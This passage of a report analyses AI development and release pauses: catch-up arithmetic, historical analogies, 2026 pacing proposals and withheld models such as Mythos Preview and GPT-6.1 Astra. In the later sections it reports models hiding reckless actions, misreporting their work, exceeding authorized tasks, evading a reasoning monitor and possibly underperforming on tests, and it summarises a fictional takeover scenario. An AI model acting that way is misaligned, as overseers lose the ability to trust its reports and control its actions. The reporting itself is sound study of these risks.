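delay = length of pause × (1 − share of missing growth recovered)

If the developer benefits only from cheaper chips, the delay is about 4.5 months (6 × 0.75). To catch up fully, the developer also needs a budget 1.8 times as large as before the pause, and enough finished data centres to use it.

| What continued during the six months | Training compute at restart | Lasting delay |
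|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1× | 6 months |
| Chips got cheaper, budget fixed | 1.22× | 4.5 months |
| Chips got cheaper, half the usual budget growth | 1.65× | 2.3 months |
| Chips, budgets and construction all stayed on trend | 2.24× | none |

"Half" in the third row is illustrative and means half on a log scale. The last row is plausible for a pause of a few months, because the developer will already have signed contracts for chips and buildings. Even with full catch-up, nobody gets the better models the developer would have trained during those six months, and the first large run after the restart still takes months.

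How much lost time cheaper chips make up depends heavily on when the pause happens. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar improved 6% a year, and a six-month pause with a fixed budget would have left a delay of 5.8 months. During the switch to Blackwell, when performance per dollar was doubling each year, the delay would have been 3.4 months. For a developer that rents its chips, the delay could even have been longer than the pause. An hour on an H100 cost about 60% more in October 2026 than a year earlier, so a fixed rental budget would have bought about 20% less after six months, and the delay would have been roughly eight months.

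Better methods shorten the delay if researchers keep working during the pause. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute would normally have grown by a factor of √15 ≈ 3.87 in six months. During a six-month pause, cheaper chips and better methods together still raise it by a factor of 1.22 × 1.73 ≈ 2.1, which is 55% of the normal growth on a log scale, and the lasting delay falls to 2.7 months. If methods improve sixfold a year, the delay falls to 2.1 months. Both results assume that research continues at full speed without any large training runs, which is doubtful if some methods can only be shown to work at scale.

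### What a developer gains and loses while it waits

Stein-Perlman suggests asking how much weaker a model trained with GPT-4's compute would have been in 2018. With methods improving threefold a year, the missing five years of improvements would have made that compute about 1/240 as effective. On this view, training later helps mainly because of the research done by then, which a pause may or may not interrupt.

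He also thinks that developers learn from doing large runs. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better. To catch up fully after a six-month pause, a developer would have to make its next run 2.24 times as large as its last. This seems manageable, since OpenAI increased training compute about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, though with difficulty. After a two-year pause, the next run would have to be 25 times as large, and the engineers would have no recent experience with anything close to that size. Full catch-up is therefore less likely after a long pause than after a short one.

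The developer can use the idle training chips for experiments, but this may not add much. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, so moving all of that to experiments would increase them by about 11%. If methods improve threefold a year and progress is proportional to experiments, which is a generous assumption, the extra gain over six months is about 6%, far less than the missing factor of 2.24. The gain would be larger if final runs now take a larger share of compute.

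Stein-Perlman doubts that developers would improve their methods faster if they couldn't train larger models. He argues that their researchers already have good reasons to look for better methods, and that people who scale up training can't easily switch to inventing new ones. One reader disagreed, arguing that researchers who expect more compute every year look for methods that use it well, and might find fundamentally more efficient ones if they expected no increase. The reader's example was RWKV, a network design that takes less compute to run than a transformer but that large developers had mostly ignored. Stein-Perlman replied that he would be surprised if developers weren't already looking for methods of this kind. Neither had evidence from a developer that had faced such a limit.

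Idle chips can also run more copies of a finished model. Another reader estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but about eight to run, so the training cluster could run over a thousand copies. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. At that rate it would double in a six-month pause, and the next model could start with twice as many copies as it would have had before the pause. That would suddenly increase what AI systems can do, even if the model were no better than expected.

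A pause sets a developer back further when AI systems help with research. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives the central estimate as about twofold, with an interval of 1.3 to 3. A developer that only withholds a model from release can still use it for research, but one that never trains the model has to rely on its predecessor, which slows work on the next one.

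*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effect of a real delay. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, while its other research continued. In the simulation, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. On that estimate, Anthropic makes up about 94% of the lost time, which is close to the full catch-up in the table and much more than cheaper chips could make up in six weeks. Nobody can yet check the simulated result against what happened.

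### Revenue from released models

A release pause can leave a developer with less money for later chips, and the same arithmetic gives the size of the effect. If lost sales reduce the training budget by a share x, the developer falls behind by

ln(1 / (1 − x)) / ln 5 years

A 10% smaller budget delays progress by a little over three weeks, and a 25% smaller budget by about two months. Lost revenue therefore has to be large or long-lasting to delay progress as much as a six-month stop in training.

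A training pause reduces revenue later than a release pause does, because the developer can keep selling its existing products. But its next product is late, and some customers may have switched to a rival by then. Anthropic warned investors about this in its prospectus, before its shares began trading in November 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes its warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reports that the prospectus also mentioned lost revenue. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely the loss is.

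Developers with outside funding depend less on releases to pay for chips. Google paid for DeepMind's research for years while getting value from it mainly through specialised products such as speech synthesis, and investors have given other developers much more than they earned from sales. But investors also respond to progress. Stein-Perlman lists revenue, investment, recruitment and user data among the ways AI progress leads to more progress, and he thinks these feedback loops make full catch-up after a pause less realistic. Progress could also hinder further progress if frightening new capabilities turned the public and governments against AI.

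Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its six-week postponement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that same day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was investors' reaction to the pause.

### Whether chips improve regardless

The arithmetic assumes that chips keep getting cheaper during a pause. For a long time, chip progress depended little on the most capable AI models, and cancelling any one model would have had little effect on chip makers. The progress came mostly from better manufacturing, sales of graphics cards for video games, and demand for narrower AI systems such as machine translation.

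This is still true of a single model. Nvidia and Google have already designed the chips that will go on sale in the next year or two, and in a shortage other buyers would quickly take any chips that one developer gave up. It is less true of AI as a whole, which has become a main market for graphics processors and the only market for Google's TPUs. Nvidia now designs whole racks for large models. If all developers stopped buying for several years, chip designers and memory manufacturers would lose much of the income that pays for new generations of chips and new factories.

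How much they would lose depends on what the pause covers. Users outside frontier AI, who probably have most of the world's AI compute, could keep buying chips. Under a ban on larger training runs, developers could also still buy chips to serve customers. The assumption is safe for a pause of a few months, however many firms take part, and for a longer pause at a single firm. It is weakest for a long, industry-wide halt, where people worry most about an overhang.

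### Pauses in other technologies

In late 2023, a researcher at AI Impacts looked for overhang in the history of other technologies. The search covered several hundred graphs, drawn from the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, which mostly record costs and production over time, and from 21 case studies of sudden technological progress. A good example would show steady growth, a pause, unusually rapid growth and then a return to the old trend. The pause had to have a cause outside the technology, such as a law or a war, and the rapid growth had to come from an input that had kept improving. The researcher also considered technologies that a government had banned and later allowed again.

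The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it did not rise significantly until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. From 1963 the record rose very fast for two years, but it did not quite reach the trend of the 1920s and 1930s, and another pause followed. Very few people were trying to break the record, and a well-funded team might have put a jet engine in a car much earlier.

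The data on optical cables looked even more like an overhang, with a pause followed by a return to the trend, but the pause had a technical cause. Moving from the third generation of cables to the fourth required engineers to make three changes work together, whereas most earlier steps had needed only one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, each with a new type of machine. Neither case shows what happens when an outside party halts a technology's development.

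Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, was a pause imposed from outside the industry and later lifted completely. The researcher found no usable data on production costs. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that prices had fallen sharply, although the large efficiency gains across industry in those years could have made alcohol cheaper.

Readers proposed, as a historical comparison, the naval treaties between the world wars, which limited battleship construction while aircraft continued to improve. By one reader's count, the US Navy's carrier strength grew about eightfold during the Second World War. The AI Impacts researcher found that the available tonnage figures were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. A naval historian objected that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, with or without the treaties.

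The researcher concluded that overhang is uncommon and that AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a ban, and suggested three reasons. First, governments seldom lift restrictions completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences asked biologists to stop all experiments with recombinant DNA, and a conference the next year replaced the ban with strict rules. Second, a ban drives away investors and skilled people, and the people come back more slowly than the money. Third, an input to the paused technology may stop improving if that technology was a main source of demand for it. This is a greater concern for AI, which is a large market for chips, than it was for fast cars, which were a negligible market for jet engines.

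Nuclear power is an example of an industry losing skills and suppliers. Safety rules raised the cost of building reactors in the United States after the 1960s, and advocates of nuclear power hope that looser rules could cut costs tenfold, to about their former level. They don't expect the millionfold drop that extending the 1960s trend to the present would imply.

Most of the technologies in the several hundred graphs never had a pause imposed from outside. Only a handful of cases are relevant, too few to estimate how often catch-up happens, and one of them showed partial catch-up. The researcher's reasons also concern bans that last for years, so they have little bearing on a developer that stops for six weeks and keeps its staff.

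A reader of the study on the AI Impacts site replied that AI may depend mainly on compute, which gets cheaper whether or not developers pause. Most other technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops when development stops. The reader's argument is only partly right, because most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. Spending doesn't rise automatically during a pause, although contracts signed beforehand can keep it rising for a year or two.

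### Old computers and new chess programs

Computer chess gives an idea of how much unused potential existing hardware can have. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tests how well a modern program, Stockfish 8, would have played on the home computers of the time. In the test, Stockfish played against slower versions of itself, and each speed was then matched to old machines. It reached Kasparov's level at the speed of a desktop processor from 1994, so no supercomputer would have been necessary with modern methods.

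*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeated the test in 2021 with direct speed measurements of old processors. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, while the programs actually running on home computers reached it only in about 2006. The gap is still about ten years. In both versions of the test, the newer software's advantage shrinks on much slower machines, because even the best method needs a certain amount of computation.

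A third test, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, separates the contributions of better programs and faster hardware. The 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much compute to match a version from about 2021, while good home processors became 8 times as fast in those eight years. By the logarithmic method, better programs account for 62% of the combined gain. The programs became about 1.5 times as efficient each year, compared with estimates of three times or more for language models. The test used only very fast games, at most 30 seconds long.

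The chess results suggest that a pause in hardware or training would leave researchers plenty to improve. But programmers took many years to find the improvements in chess, and they had modern computers for testing. Stockfish's developers play thousands of quick games to check each change. Researchers with only the computers of 1997 would have found fewer of these improvements, or found them later. Chess programs based on neural networks, which are closer to today's AI models, also performed much worse on old machines than Stockfish 8 did.

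### One firm or all of them

Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that when a single developer pauses, its rivals can use each extra week to release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. A developer needs all three to catch up later, so it will recover less of the lost time if it pauses alone. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that holding back the company's Mythos model from February to June 2026 probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches.

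Developers have written this problem into their safety policies. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI reserved the right in 2025 to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a related reason for withdrawing its commitment to pause. According to the new policy text quoted by Axios, the result could be "a world that is less safe" if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. This reasoning assumes that the more careful developer can't regain its position. It is strongest if growth resumes after a pause without making up the lost time, and much weaker if a pause of several weeks sets a developer back only days.

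The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American developers increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary but none could risk starting one alone.

Rivals further behind may slow down when the leaders do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't train on American models' answers, copy proven methods, or buy similar training tasks for less money. A six-month American pause would erase nearly all of the American lead if Chinese firms continued at full speed, but ChinaTalk expects a smaller loss because they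 would have less to copy. It thinks limits on compute or automated research would lose American firms part of their lead but probably not all of it, while longer delays before release would preserve the lead or even widen it.

With training compute growing fivefold a year, a developer that gives up half of its compute is also set back by only about five months (ln 2 / ln 5 years). But close competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend less on copying each other, so neither could count on the other slowing down.

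If all firms pause together, the world's stock of AI chips limits how far they can catch up. The stock grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 1.6-fold during a six-month pause. If developers resumed with the same share of the stock as before, they would recover 57% of the missing growth in training compute and end up 2.6 months behind. They could catch up further only by taking chips from other uses. An individual firm could catch up fully by buying a larger share of the available chips, but firms can't all do this at once.

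A general pause also has to be hard to evade. Stein-Perlman expects governments could monitor training runs above 10^26 FLOP much more easily than runs above 10^20 FLOP. Any fixed threshold becomes harder to enforce as chips improve, because more organisations can reach it. If only one country imposes the limit, developers elsewhere gain, which gives that country a reason to drop the limit suddenly.

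### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter. In it, they said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* both stress that the signatories did not ask for a pause. The letter therefore does not restrict chips, training or releases. The tools the signatories want are meant to slow automated AI research if that becomes necessary.

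Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer. In his view, a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. He proposed three steps:

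1. Each company gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei explicitly did not propose to halt training. The evaluators would not stop anything by themselves, but a company would have to satisfy them that it had spent enough time on safety, which could delay a release. The limits in the second step would slow training and research. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted to restrict chips only for China, through controls on exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. American firms' supply of chips would continue to grow, so if they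 slowed training for a year and then stopped coordinating, they would have the chips to catch up quickly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out principles for legislation. He suggested that the government should be able to block both releases and internal training, and that a developer should have to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying a much more capable model internally to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also supports three bills on chip controls.

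Lifland estimated that if a waiting period of 60 to 90 days applied to every model improvement from January 2027, AI systems would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. With a 14-day waiting period, the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work. These figures are all medians of wide distributions. A waiting period repeats with every new model, so its effects add up, unlike those of a single postponed training run. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, still considers 14 days far too short. He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because the previous model could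 keep helping with research during each wait.

None of these estimates comes near a lasting delay of one or two years. A rough extrapolation from the six-month example suggests that a one-year delay would require a pause of about 16 months if all firms stopped training, budgets stayed fixed and only chips improved. If methods also improved threefold a year throughout, the pause would have to last about 27 months. A two-year delay would require a pause twice as long in each case. If firms kept raising their spending on chips, the same delay would require a still longer pause.

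Other groups disagree about whether changes on that scale are wise. Under the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the United States and China would stop frontier research for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and he favours limits on the compute that companies use for AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of a slowdown outweigh its drawbacks. If automated research became dangerous enough, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading existing AI. Chips and revenue would then keep growing, which would give companies more resources to catch up later.

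An agreement between governments looked unlikely in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

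## What happened when finished models were withheld from the public

OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. In between, it trained the model further to follow instructions and asked outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. Microsoft was already running a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in February. Meanwhile, the public was getting excited about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched in November 2022 with an older and weaker model. Much of the delay was ordinary product work, so it was only partly a release pause. In 2026, by contrast, developers and the US government deliberately kept working models from the public.

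### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a review of the model's alignment (whether it does what its developer intends). It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic also published a 244-page system card on the model's abilities and risks, although it did not intend to release the model.

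Anthropic wrote in the card that the model scored far higher on many benchmarks than Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, and that it had decided against general release because of this increase in capability. Its main concern was the model's skill at attacking computer systems. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could improve their defences before less careful developers had similar models.

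The forum post *claude mythos preview system card* quotes Anthropic as saying that it had come to use Mythos Preview "quite broadly" internally, often with more permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models, because it was usually very reliable. In rare cases, however, the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so. Withholding the model made it harder for outsiders to misuse it but did not reduce the risk of such failures in Anthropic's own systems.

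Anthropic also kept working on the model while the public could not use it, as shown by the existence of a newer checkpoint, or saved version. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried this checkpoint and an earlier one on a test range, a simulated network that a model has to break into step by step. The earlier checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 runs and the newer one in 6 of 10. That difference could be luck, since a newer checkpoint that was no better than the earlier one would still get six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time.

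On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a related model with safeguards for general use, 105 days after staff began to use Mythos Preview and 63 days after the announcement. Mythos itself remained available only to trusted users. The delay stopped sales to the public and most outside testing, but Anthropic's own use and development continued. Amodei later said the delay had probably lost the company much of its lead.

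### The US government's interruption of Fable 5

The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 within weeks of its release. As a result, Anthropic withdrew Fable and the version of Mythos that trusted partners had been using, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The controls cut off more people than Anthropic's own delay had. During that delay, in the spring, selected companies could still use Mythos to find weaknesses in their software. The controls ended that access and also took Fable away from ordinary customers who had already begun to use it.

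The effect inside Anthropic is less clear. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, says the controls may have delayed internal use of Fable but did not delay its development. One possible reason for a delay in internal use is that US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, even if the employee works in the United States. If the order worked that way, some foreign staff would have lost access. The essay gives no details, so this case is only weak evidence that a government can slow research by restricting a release.

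The US government also kept OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from the public, according to the same essay. None of these measures lasted. Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, though it still acknowledges on its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* that releasing models as capable as Mythos Preview to the general public carries risks.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and intended it to do more complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. These faults matter more in a model that works for long periods on its own, because nobody is watching each step.

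News reports at the end of September differed on whether OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or dropped it. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had scrapped the release. This was the more accurate description, because OpenAI never put the model on sale and moved on to GPT-6.2.

The cancellation applied to the public release, and OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for research and further training. Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests that a model can fall short of that bar and still be acceptable for some internal work. Customers kept access to GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and within days also got GPT-6.1 Sol, a lighter model for everyday tasks.

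OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), 50 days after it announced the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancelled model had been planned for October, so the public waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better Astra. The cancellation did not cause all of that delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also paused training for its most capable systems and had only recently resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access.

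GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly better than GPT-6 Astra at some tasks. In an OpenAI test with recently disclosed weaknesses in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). It also cost developers 20% less. The public got this model 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, despite the cancelled release in between.

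*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as finding that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting their work. Poor reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, so the company released its replacement with a milder form of the same kind of problem. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Because these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, they don't show how much better GPT-6.2 Astra behaves than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

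OpenAI used the time to add safeguards. Before it expanded internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra in its programming tool Codex, it assessed the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments more thoroughly and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Some of this work protects OpenAI itself, which a release pause does not do. In early tests, both models had been easier to manipulate into breaking their rules than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted which requests they refuse.

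### Delays by region

Developers also sometimes release a model in one region and withhold it in another. GovAI collected 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026 and compared their availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States. The developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

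Few of these delays kept people from the best model available elsewhere. UK users never had to wait for the model with the highest ECI score. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-scoring model, but programmers in the EU could use it through Anthropic's API (the interface for building a model into other software) as soon as Americans could.

GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases across the two regions and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, especially data protection rules about training on personal data. Nine had other main causes, such as a compute shortage or missing language support. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused any of them, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

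These delays changed which regions had access but didn't slow the developer. GovAI compared availability with the United States, so a model that isn't on sale in any country doesn't count as delayed. GovAI found no publicly released model that developers delayed or withheld in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026, a period when Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview worldwide. By then, GovAI thought US national security concerns might be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

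### How a delay distorts public measures

The ECI dates a model by its release. If a developer uses a model for some time before releasing it, the index places that capability too late. At a steady rate of progress, the size of the error is

gap = yearly growth × days of delay / 365

Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally 105 days before it released Fable 5. At its rate of 14 points a year, the frontier would advance about 4 points in that time (14 × 105 / 365). This figure is only illustrative, because Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are different models and Anthropic may have made a lot of progress in that time or only a little.

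For a single model, 4 points is less than the uncertainty in the score. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 at 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. Over many models, though, the effect on the trend depends on whether delays are getting longer. If every developer always waits 105 days, the line shifts to a later date but keeps its slope. If the delay changes over the year, the slope changes as well:

| Delay during the year | Growth of the best existing models | Growth of the best released models |
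|---|---|---|
| 105 days throughout | 14 points | 14 points |
| Rises from 0 to 105 days | 14 points | 10 points |
| Falls from 105 days to 0 | 14 points | 18 points |

Development proceeded at the same speed in all three rows, but a researcher who sees only released models could mistake the second for a slowdown and the third for a sudden acceleration.

OpenAI's o3 lets us check the formula against real scores. Epoch AI's table lists its publication date as 20 December 2024, when OpenAI first presented it, and its release date as 16 April 2025, 117 days later. o3 scores 147.3, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, scores 142.0. Before o3's release, OpenAI may therefore have had a model about 5 points better than one of the strongest publicly available models, close to the 4.5 points that the formula gives for 117 days. However, o3's score is for the version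 released in April, and the December version may have been better or worse.

Epoch AI's table also includes the AI Co-Mathematician, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2026. Epoch AI marks it as unreleased and gives no score. Even when Epoch AI tests a model early, it lists the public release date. Some test versions of GPT-5.5 are named as pre-release, but Epoch AI dates them all to 23 April, when the model was released publicly.

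Testing by a few chosen outsiders does not fully replace public access. OpenAI's own biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. In cybersecurity, AISI placed the model among the best, but the security firm Irregular found no progress since GPT-6 Astra. thezvi guesses that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed, which would explain part of the disagreement. Specialists disagree this much about a model that the public can use, so outsiders can say even less about one they know only from its developer's results.

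### Whether internal use speeds up research

OpenAI said other models played a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for the company, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A model can do this work inside the company without being released to the public.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the "High" level for self-improvement in its safety framework. This means that OpenAI considers it able to contribute substantially to the improvement of AI systems. OpenAI's statement covers only released models, so an unreleased one may have reached that level earlier. OpenAI based its assessment on five tests:

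- Finding out from code and logs why one of OpenAI's research experiments failed.
- Writing a small program that performs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip.
- Reducing the time it takes to train a small language model to a given accuracy.
- Improving an already trained model on a particular task, with limited time and compute.
- Training and refining a model on data from a machine-learning competition.

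thezvi describes the jump on the third test as huge. But the tests measure what a model can do on well-defined tasks, and most of them use small models or short runs. A good score is weak evidence that the model can find methods whose benefit appears only at a large scale.

Anthropic measured its internal use directly, reporting in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. The steep rise began in the months when Anthropic was using Mythos Preview and the public was not. However, Anthropic counted its own work and used its own models to rate it, and the share of work Claude led doesn't measure how much it sped up research. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic's models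 were improving about twice as fast with AI's help in November. To explain that speedup, Claude would have to help a great deal with the work that people still led, or lead much more of it by then.

None of this evidence compares a developer that withheld a model with one that released it. Developers can use a model in their own research whether or not they release it, as Anthropic would have done with Mythos Preview. Withholding a model gives a developer an advantage because rivals don't have it, and perhaps because it frees chips that would otherwise have served customers. A release pause is therefore unlikely to slow a developer's research directly, but the present data is not enough to tell whether a pause speeds that research up.

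### Effects on rivals and outside researchers

Competitors can train on a released model's answers or use the model as a programmer or research assistant, and developers have begun to restrict both uses. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, OpenAI strengthened its protection against unauthorised distillation in GPT-6.2, and Anthropic has begun to block some uses of its models for advanced AI research. A release pause completely prevents both uses while it lasts, unless someone steals the model.

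Withholding a finished model doesn't stop rivals from learning that such a model is possible. They learned a lot about what Mythos Preview could do from Anthropic's system card. OpenAI had similarly described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 without publishing its parameters. Two years later, Meta gave researchers OPT-175B, which it had built to match GPT-3.

In 2026, the lag was much shorter. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had been on average about four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones. The lag was shorter than the seven months or so that 8 points would take at 14 a year because the score of the best closed model rises in jumps. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April with a score of 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached five months before. Three days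 later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap to the best closed model widened to almost 8 points.

The time open-weight models take to catch up after a delayed release could show whether withholding a model slows other developers. Suppose a developer withholds a model for 105 days, and open-weight models usually catch up 120 days after a release. If other developers don't need the release to make progress, they will match the model 120 days after it could have come out, which is only 15 days after it does. If they depend on the release entirely, they will match the model 120 days after it comes out. ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind without copying suggests a result somewhere in between. One delayed release is not enough to test this, because the usual lag varies by months, but a series of them would be informative.

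Outside researchers, including those who work on AI safety, lose access too. They can't look for faults in the model, and a few invited testers will miss some that millions of users would find. The developer also loses feedback and revenue. These losses seem to have been small for OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, when it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

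### The case against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment* makes the most detailed argument that release pauses can do harm. Its author calls the essay less polished than usual and tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

The argument is about how a misaligned AI, or an AI serving a small group of people, might take power. In this scenario, a developer uses a model internally to build a better one, then releases the better model to the public. If that model has the goal of taking over and is able to, it does so at this point. Otherwise, the developer uses it internally to build the next one. Although the takeover would happen after a release, withholding models that fail a pre-release test would probably come too late once a misaligned model carries out all AI research, because in the author's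 view the model that does the research largely determines its successor's goals.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, illustrates this argument. A model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5, although humanity survives until 2030. During these months, only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving. The public's models are months behind, which is one reason nobody takes effective action. Because the scenario is fictional, it shows only that the argument is coherent.

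The author also argues that delays do harm now. Society has less time to understand a new capability, a few people control the most powerful models, and researchers have to study weaker ones. Limited access for partners, as in Project Glasswing, provides few of the benefits of a full release. The author therefore thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because it posed little risk of a global catastrophe. Anthropic judged the danger of cyberattacks serious enough to wait. Partners with early access could repair some weaknesses before attackers had a comparable model, but the author does not estimate how much harm this prevented.

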